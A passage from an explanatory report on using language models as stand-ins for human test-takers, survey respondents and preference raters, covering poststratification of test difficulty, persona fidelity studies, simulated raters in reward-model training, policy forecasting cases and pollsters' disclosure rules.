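Here w is the group's share of the people tested. Women made up 66% of the original ICAR sample, so if men did 9 points better on a question, the women's rate would be about 3 points below the overall rate. A single country is a much smaller part of TIMSS, so its rate differs from the overall rate by almost the whole gap between it and the other countries.

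The table gives the average error in percentage points and the correlation between estimated and actual success rates. A high correlation means that the estimates rise and fall with the actual rates from question to question.

| Source of the estimate | ICAR error | ICAR correlation | TIMSS error | TIMSS correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's rate, unadjusted | 6.8 | 0.95 | 12.9 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 3.0 | 0.98 | 12.4 | 0.64 |
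| Llama 4 | 3.3 | 0.97 | 16.4 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 0.96 | 15.4 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.3 | 0.92 | 12.1 | 0.71 |
| Grok 3 | 4.3 | 0.94 | 15.4 | 0.53 |

On ICAR, every model had a smaller error than the baseline, and the best model's error was less than half the baseline's. This is evidence that a language model can adjust for differences in age, sex or country. However, ICAR's results by sex and age group have been public for years, so some of the models' answers could come from memory.

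On TIMSS, only two of the five models had a smaller error than the baseline, by less than a point, and all five had lower correlations. A researcher who wanted to know which questions are hardest for pupils worldwide would have done better using one country's results unchanged. In Ratto's comparison of opinions, models also did worse than a simple baseline.

The correlations are not perfectly comparable, because the baseline figure is an average of separate correlations for each country, while each model's figure seems to pool its predictions for all countries, which could lower it. But when Romero and colleagues calculated country-level correlations for the models' estimates, the better of two clusters of countries reached only about 0.59, so pooling is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

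On PISA, the models' average errors were between 8.7 and 11.2 points. Romero and colleagues report no unadjusted baseline for PISA, so these figures don't show whether the models helped. The researchers expect better models and more explicit calibration to improve results on varied tests like TIMSS. That may well happen, since all five models date from 2025 or earlier, but showing it would again require a comparison with the unadjusted baseline.

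A simpler correction might also work well. Unadjusted TIMSS rates rank the questions correctly but are at the wrong level, as would happen if one country's pupils did better than the rest on nearly every question. A researcher who had both national and international results for some questions could measure the average gap and subtract it from the national results for the other questions, as in rectification. Romero and colleagues did not test this.

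### Estimates for the whole world

The check on known groups extrapolated from some of the people who took a test to all of them. The estimates that set the scales extrapolate much further, from 15-year-old pupils or British adults to everyone alive, and no human results exist to compare them with.

Romero and colleagues report how far each model's estimates for the world were from the success rates of the people tested, and treat these distances as errors. But the world's population should differ from a sample of pupils, so a small distance could mean that the model hardly adjusted the pupils' success rate. The distances are more useful for showing how much the models disagree.

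| Test | Smallest average distance (points) | Largest average distance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TIMSS | 8.8 (DeepSeek V3.1) | 44.5 (GPT-4.1 and Llama 4) |
| PISA | 13.2 (DeepSeek V3.1) | 33.3 (GPT-4.1) |
| ICAR | 16.6 (DeepSeek V3.1) | 33.6 (Grok 3) |
| UK Biobank | 18.4 (DeepSeek V3.1) | 41.2 (Grok 3) |
| ReliabilityBench | 10.3 (GPT-4.1) | 27.9 (Llama 4) |

If one set of estimates differs from the pupils' results by 9 points on average and another by 45, the two sets must differ from each other by at least 36 points on average. Suppose 60% of pupils answered a TIMSS question correctly and both models expect the world to do worse. DeepSeek might estimate 51%, which puts the question at level 0.29, and GPT-4.1 might estimate 15%, which puts it at level 0.82. At least one of the models must be badly wrong, but the data don't show which.

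The estimates may also be least reliable for the people the tests represent worst. Romero and colleagues sorted the TIMSS countries into two clusters by how the models performed on them. In the cluster that included the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, the correlation was about 0.59. In the other, which included Egypt, Morocco, Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea and Finland, it was about 0.02, so the models essentially could not predict which questions would be hard.

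Romero and colleagues attribute the difference between the clusters to cultural distance from the mostly Western text that models learn from, and warn that the scales could make Western schooling the world's standard of difficulty. The warning is reasonable, but the analysis doesn't establish the cause. They formed the clusters from the models' performance and interpreted them afterward, without measuring culture separately. Finland doesn't fit a purely cultural explanation well, and they suggest that the models misjudge the order in which some countries teach topics. The clusters also differed much less in average error (13.8 and 15.1 points) than in correlation.

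### Whether a model can play a less able person

Simulated respondents could in principle supply the missing cell averages. A researcher could write personas for groups that no test has reached, such as Indonesian farmers over 50 who left school at 12, have a language model answer the question as each persona, and poststratify the results. This would work only if the simulated farmers failed as often as real ones, which is doubtful because web text contains few wrong answers and little writing by people with less schooling.

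In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), language models took a reading test while role-playing fifth-grade pupils in Norway. Real pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly on average, and their scores varied considerably. The simulated pupils' scores were nearly perfect, even though one prompt stated that the pupil might not always answer correctly.

Two groups of real pupils differed by 0.006 on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The leading models differed from the real pupils by 0.634 to 0.773, more than random answers did. More capable models did worse, and no census weights could correct the mismatch.

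Making a persona less thoughtful did not help either. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) tested personas with five levels of reflection on questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. For example, many people say that a runner who overtakes the person in second place is now first, when the correct answer is second. In tests of different settings on 150 of the personas, including different amounts of randomness, none gave the tempting answer unless the prompt said that plausible wrong answers were the correct way to play the role. With that prompt, 10.2% of the answers were the tempting ones.

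*StudentSim* (2026) describes a general explanation by Yuan and colleagues, the "competence paradox", in which a capable model's habits of reasoning well and being helpful override an instruction to know less. In a 2025 study by Martynova and colleagues, also cited in *StudentSim*, instructors found simulated students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language and emotionally flat.

The same problem affects opinion surveys that include factual questions to measure how many people don't know the answer. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), the Pew report on digital twins, has a chapter on certainty and factual knowledge.

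A model can fail reliably when the prompt specifies the mistake. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a simulated student with no persona solved 98.1% of 106 mathematics problems, but 6.6% when the model was given a particular misconception to adopt. Tutoring then removed most of the misconceptions, raising the figure to 81.3%.

This result shows that models can give wrong answers, but not how often each group gives them. To simulate the Indonesian farmers, a researcher would first have to find out which mistakes they make and how many make each one. A prompt with the right frequencies would reproduce what the researcher had already learned from real people.

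### Ranking questions by difficulty

Simulated students are more useful for predicting which questions people find hard. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) compared simulated students with real ones on mathematics questions. Correlations between simulated and real difficulty reached 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Simulating students worked better than asking a model directly how hard a question was, the kind of request Romero and colleagues make. For opinions, asking directly had usually worked better than having personas each choose one answer.

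Models that were worse at mathematics generally produced better simulated pupils. A model that gets every question right can't show which ones are difficult. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) suggests the same explanation for medical exams, but adds that a very weak model's mistakes may have little to do with what examinees find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) likewise cites evidence that weaker models may match students only by coincidence. It also describes a system that picks models to represent different levels of ability, but matching the models to the levels requires real students' answers.

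As with the ratings of personal-care products, a model can produce a good ranking even when its success rates are far too high. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) criticises earlier studies for reporting only ranking correlations, without checking whether a model's ability matches that of a particular school grade.

Simulated pupils also make different mistakes from real pupils. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, the two groups had the same most common wrong answer on only 31% to 47% of questions, slightly better than chance. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) argues that many simulations assume weaker students just make more errors, when they may make different kinds of error. It therefore builds personas from patterns in real students' answers, which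 makes them more realistic but limits the method to people who have already taken a test.

For now, the most defensible use of simulated results is to screen new questions before a human trial. According to the study of medical exams, they aren't accurate enough to replace such trials but could flag questions that look unusually easy or hard.

### What a poststratified estimate would need

To estimate abilities for the whole world, researchers would first need to define who counts. Romero and colleagues include people of all ages and states of health, even babies, and acknowledge that this makes "human level" easier for an AI system to reach. The effect on the scale may be small. If a tenth of the population could never succeed, excluding them would raise a success rate of 8% to 8.9%, which lowers the level by only 0.05.

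The researcher would then divide this population into cells and find each cell's size and success rate. An invented example for the walking question, limited to people aged 15 and over, shows why results from pupils aren't enough.

| Group | Share of the population | Success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| In education | 10% | 19% | 1.9 points |
| Finished secondary school | 50% | 12% | 6.0 points |
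| Left earlier or never attended | 40% | 2% | 0.8 points |
| Everyone | 100% | | 8.7% |

PISA data could improve the estimate only for the 10% who are in education, and PISA tests just one age. Reweighting its pupils by sex and country would still give an estimate close to 19%. The overall rate depends mostly on adults who finished secondary school. If 20% of them could solve the problem instead of 12%, the overall rate would rise from 8.7% to 12.7%.

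The OECD, which also runs PISA, tests people aged 16 to 65 in its Survey of Adult Skills, but mainly in richer countries. The survey has its own questions, so its results don't directly show how many adults would solve a PISA problem. Researchers could predict this with item response theory, which places people's abilities and questions' difficulties on one scale, but they would need some people to answer questions from both tests.

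People outside school need separate tests, probably at home and in their own language. Leaving them out changes the estimate even for 15-year-olds. If a fifth of a country's 15-year-olds are out of school, and 19% of pupils but only 2% of the others could solve the walking problem, the rate for the whole age group is 15.6%. Giving pupils extra weight to represent the others would assume that the two groups are equally able, which is the least plausible case of the within-cell assumption.

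Dividing people by country, age, sex and schooling would quickly multiply the number of cells, and many would contain few people or none. MRP could estimate these cells if the sample included some people of each age and level of schooling. A language model's estimate could be one of the predictors, as in Kim's study of Korean media use. The researcher could withhold whole countries, including some where the models failed to rank TIMSS questions, such as Egypt and Indonesia, and check whether adding the model's estimate made the results for the withheld countries more accurate.

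## Simulated publics in alignment and policy work

Some AI developers now use simulated people to rate a model's replies, and consultants and researchers propose using them to forecast how a population would respond to a policy. Correcting errors is more urgent in these uses than in research estimates, because an error can change how a model behaves, or which policy a government chooses, before anyone compares the simulation with real answers.

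### Simulated raters

During post-training, developers show raters two replies to the same request and ask which is better. Many developers then fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score that predicts these choices:

P(a rater prefers reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This formula is called the Bradley-Terry model. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly. Human raters cost far more than a language model standing in for them. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a vendor hired 3,603 people in five countries at $28 to $90 an hour.

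*The Persona Fidelity Gap*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much of the range of real preferences language-model personas cover. The study used a version of the Bradley-Terry model to place about 268,000 Amazon reviewers on a map where people with similar tastes are close together, then placed personas from two open language models on the same map. Personas based on a real reviewer's history came much closer to the real distribution than invented ones, but only 4.6% to 9.4% of the real reviewers had a persona nearby. Personas within a group were also more alike than matched real reviewers, with similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.99 compared with 0.56 to 0.68, where 1 means the same tastes.

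A developer who checked only individual items could miss this, because the personas' rank accuracy on items was 72% to 85%. The study measured tastes in products, so the gap may be larger or smaller for chatbot replies. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found an even more extreme loss of variety in product testing, where all the personas together picked an average of only 1.16 different options for their first click. Training a model to play personas may not help. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), it narrowed the simulated population in both models tested.

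Suppose 60% of real users prefer the shorter of two replies. The reward model should score the shorter reply log(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.41, above the longer one. If 95% of simulated raters prefer the shorter reply, the difference becomes log(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, about seven times as large. The chatbot then learns to treat a mild preference as a near-consensus, and the 40% of users who preferred the longer reply have little influence on its behavior.

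One way to keep more of the variety is to start from real people's survey answers. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92. Each country's 100 respondents match its full survey sample on sex, age and education. Language models turned each person's answers into requests for advice, each with one reply that the person would be expected to prefer and one that they would not. But the roughly 500,000 resulting preferences are still a model's inferences, because the respondents never saw the replies.

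Agarwal and colleagues trained separate models for five of the countries, which reduced the error in matching national values by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. Their reference scores for national values came from a study of more than 17,300 middle managers, so a model could match a country's managers more closely without better matching other groups, such as farmers. In a second test, people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' replies more typical of their country's values. The researchers also wanted evaluators in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but the recruitment platform had too few people there.

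### Weighting real raters

The closest evidence that the mix of raters affects a trained model comes from real raters. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' traits and preferences. They aimed to make the raters resemble US adults on seven traits, including age, education, ethnicity and religion, using targets from the Census Bureau and, for religion, from Pew.

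They tried two methods. The first used a lottery to pick a panel of 145 raters who met the targets within a tolerance of 10%, and trained only on that panel's preferences. The second kept every rater and minimised a weighted average:

training loss = Σᵢ wᵢ × (average loss on rater i's comparisons) / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is rater i's chance of being picked in the lottery, which is higher for people from scarce groups. Averaging within each rater first gives someone who made 100 comparisons the same influence as someone with the same weight who made ten.

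Sana and colleagues scored the models against 75 rules that a representative American panel had helped to write. Models trained on the lottery panel ranked first, and the weighted models ranked above those trained on everyone equally. The differences grew with model size. However, the lottery and weighting methods have the same objective on average, and the researchers drew only one lottery panel, so part of that panel's lead could come from which 145 people they happened to draw.

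The panel also included people from several countries, although its targets described Americans. Using their preferences to represent Americans again relies on the within-cell assumption, in this case that people with the same seven traits want the same things from a chatbot wherever they live.

### Simulated input to a model's rules

Some developers train models to follow a written list of principles, often called a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic asked real members of the public to propose and vote on principles, and this project produced the 75 rules that Sana and colleagues used. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process still amounted to majority rule, since the principles most participants chose would govern the model even when it served people who disagreed.

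*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens draft a constitution and revise it over time. They would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreements stay on the record. The researchers used simulated participants only to test the procedure. The procedure held up when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as 75% of the deliberative body's members meant well. The simulated participants did not represent any real population, so there was no target to weight their responses to, which is reasonable when testing whether a procedure resists sabotage.

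Asking a language model which rules the public wants would be much riskier. Its answer would partly reflect the values its developers had already trained into it. In the GlobalOpinionQA tests, those values were closest to those of a few mostly Western countries. Asking several models might not reveal the problem, because they share many errors.

### Forecasting responses to a policy

In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) of the consultancy PwC used simulated people to predict behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic. They represented the population of the United Arab Emirates with ten personas, nine expatriates and one national. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to estimate how likely each persona was to go to work, shop or use public transport under the restrictions in force on a given day.

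The researchers averaged the ten answers and corrected the average against Google's records of people's movements:

predicted movement = α × average probability + β

The correction, with α and β fitted separately for six kinds of place using a year of data, reduced the typical error from 78.3 to 25.8 percentage points. A conventional machine-learning model had an error of 32.5 points.

The simulation's whole advantage came from workplaces, where its error was 7.6 points, compared with 70.5 for the conventional model. Across the other five kinds of place, its average error was 29.4 points, compared with 24.9 for the conventional model. The correction also used only totals, so it could not show whether the model was wrong about construction workers or office staff. A policy that nobody has tried would also have no record from which to estimate α and β.

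### A reactor decision that the simulations would have reversed

The strongest evidence of potential harm comes from a reconstruction of a real policy decision. In 2017 a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Its members answered a survey, studied arguments from both sides, and then discussed the question for three days.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, repeated the process with six language models. They built 498 personas from the records of first-survey participants, chosen to match the panel on sex, age and initial opinion. Each persona gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but the model had to infer the person's opinion. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

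| Stage | Real panel | Six models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After studying the arguments | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority against the reactors, while the real panel recommended resuming construction. The sample already had the right mix of initial opinions, so the errors in the first row were within-cell errors, which weighting cannot remove. The simulated discussion, unlike the real one, also had no experts or moderators, which may explain part of the gap in the last row.

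All six models could correctly state what the panel had recommended when asked directly, but this information did not help them. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model's result more than two points closer to the real result.

The same researchers put eight policy questions to 640 personas from NVIDIA's Korean set. Answers from their main model, GPT-6-sol, differed from human surveys by an average of 31 points, and reweighting the personas to match the surveys' demographic mix barely changed the results. Among real respondents, 54% preferred stricter penalties to voluntary efforts as a way to solve environmental problems, compared with 43% of the personas. An error of just over four points would be enough to reverse that majority.

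On another question, 39% of real respondents preferred higher parental-leave benefits to more flexible working hours, but almost none of the personas did. A ministry that relied on the simulation would have concluded that hardly anyone objected to putting flexible hours first.

### Whose views the weights count

Someone has to decide which people to count before applying census weights, so the weights are less neutral than they look, even though they give every person the same influence. Census data can't determine which population should guide a decision. Nine of the ten personas in the PwC study were expatriates, which is reasonable for predicting how many people will stay at home during a lockdown. A study of what Emirati citizens want from their government would need a different population.

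Researchers also have to choose whether to weight countries or people equally. PLURAL includes 100 people per country, although India has about 85 times as many people as Zimbabwe. This does not matter when each country has its own model. But suppose a developer trains one model for both countries, and 30% of Indians and 80% of Zimbabweans want it to defer to parents' wishes. Support is 55% if the countries are weighted equally and about 31% if people are, and neither figure contains a statistical error.

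Smaller decisions about weights also matter. Sana and colleagues' seven traits did not include political party, so their panel could match the census and still lean toward one party. They also set no quota for people who answered "other" or declined to state a trait, so the lottery determined those people's share of the panel.

Equal weights also ignore how much a decision affects each person. In a vote on how a chatbot should discuss deafness, census weights would give deaf people only a small share of the vote, in proportion to their numbers. A developer could give them more influence, but would have to justify how much. *Living constitutions* proposes marking provisions as contested, which would at least keep an outvoted group's objection visible.

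### When a simulation is good enough

Supporters of simulation often present it as preparation for asking people. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes simulated publics as cheap, ethically safe testbeds that let researchers explore a debate before involving real people. The task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) sees a similar use. Rothschild and colleagues suggest having a model complete a questionnaire many times to find ambiguous wording or questions that respondents can never reach. Wrong opinions from the model do little harm in this case because the researcher is testing the questionnaire.

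The task force considers it riskier to fill gaps in human data with simulated answers, and riskiest to replace human respondents entirely. Simulation would save the most money for groups that are too expensive to survey, but the task force doubts its use there because it expects simulated answers to be least accurate for the populations that cost the most to interview. Kim's Korean study gives supporters of simulation some encouragement, but its simulated rates helped only as one predictor in a model fitted to real people's answers.

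Five members of the task force also contributed to *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research* (2026), an essay in *Nature* by Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues. They regard the replacement of human respondents as a real risk to the field, but argue for a measured response because survey research has adapted to disruptive technologies before.

In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) set more specific conditions for political parties using simulated focus groups. A party that wants to learn how voters form and defend their views in conversation should always use real people. Simulated voters tend to agree too readily, drift from their assigned personas and suppress minority views, so they cannot show how a real group would reach its conclusions.

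Simulation is more acceptable for comparing campaign messages, but higher-stakes decisions need more human evidence. Personas invented by a model may be enough for internal brainstorming. For decisions that a party can easily reverse, Novelli and colleagues recommend personas based on population data, preferably checked with real people. For expensive or public decisions, such as paid advertising, they require that check before the party uses the simulation to choose what to test, and real focus groups or experiments before it acts. Novelli told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that a party should not rely on simulated voters to decide, for example, whether to join an alliance with another party.

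These conditions also address problems that better accuracy would not solve. A party faction could run simulations until one supported its position. Staff who stop running real focus groups could lose the ability to interpret them, for example to tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm. Novelli and colleagues answer the objection that people said the same about calculators by arguing that this kind of judgment takes years of practice, so a party cannot rebuild it during an electoral crisis. They concede that a party with no tradition of such research might be better off with cheap evidence than with none. Nobody has yet tested whether parties that meet these conditions make better decisions.

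### Asking people and predicting their answers

Even if a model could predict everyone's answers perfectly, a government would still have reasons to consult people. Someone at a public meeting can raise a problem that no questionnaire mentions, refuse to accept the choices on offer, or later hold officials to their promises. Consultation also gives people a part in the decision. Even a perfect election forecast could not replace the election, because the winner's right to govern comes from the votes.

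Some researchers have proposed digital twins that would act as political delegates for individual citizens. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) takes a more cautious approach because of concerns about privacy, manipulation and the loss of political skills. Its twins instead represent the recorded positions of political parties, as an aid to human decisions.

Deliberation can also change people's opinions, so their answers before a discussion may poorly predict their answers afterward. A good enough simulation might predict these changes, but current ones do not seem to model the discussion itself. When Jang, Min and colleagues kept simulated participants from seeing one another's contributions, most groups still reached nearly the same final positions. In the reactor experiment, participants were also less likely to change sides when an argument came from another participant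 than when the same argument had no stated source.

Simulated opinion could also influence real opinion. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that politicians might use AI to learn what the public thinks and then reflect it back to the public. Voters would then be responding partly to opinions that nobody had held.

The practical argument for simulating a citizens' panel is that most decisions never involve a real one. Panels are slow and expensive, and an official without one may guess. A simulation that raises an overlooked objection would be better than guessing. Jang, Min and colleagues see more promise in using simulations this way than in using them to predict opinion, because their simulated participants nearly doubled their number of distinct reasons during a debate, and most gave reasons for both sides.

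This reply works better for arguments than for numbers, because an official can judge whether an objection is sound without knowing how many people share it. But the researchers had no benchmark for whether the simulated arguments matched real people's concerns, so a simulation could list many reasons and still omit the one that matters most to a group that writes little online.

### Disclosure rules for pollsters

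AAPOR's members added rules on simulated respondents to their ethics code in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines research participants as human beings and says researchers should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for data created by AI. Under the code, anyone who includes simulated cases in a study of public opinion must identify them. If a sample mixes people and simulated respondents, the description must make that clear.

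Researchers must also disclose how they generated the simulated answers, how many human responses they collected, and at which steps people checked the AI's work. Existing rules still require pollsters to name the traits used for weighting and the source of each population total, and to explain how the weights account for any combination of data sources. These details would let readers see whether a correction used real answers or only adjusted the mix of personas.

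The code does not ban simulated respondents or set a minimum standard of accuracy. The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne goes further and excludes results from simulated respondents, as it explains in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026).

AAPOR wrote its code for public opinion and survey research. A developer who trains a reward model on simulated raters may never publish an estimate of public opinion, in which case the code would not require the developer to disclose who the raters were meant to represent.
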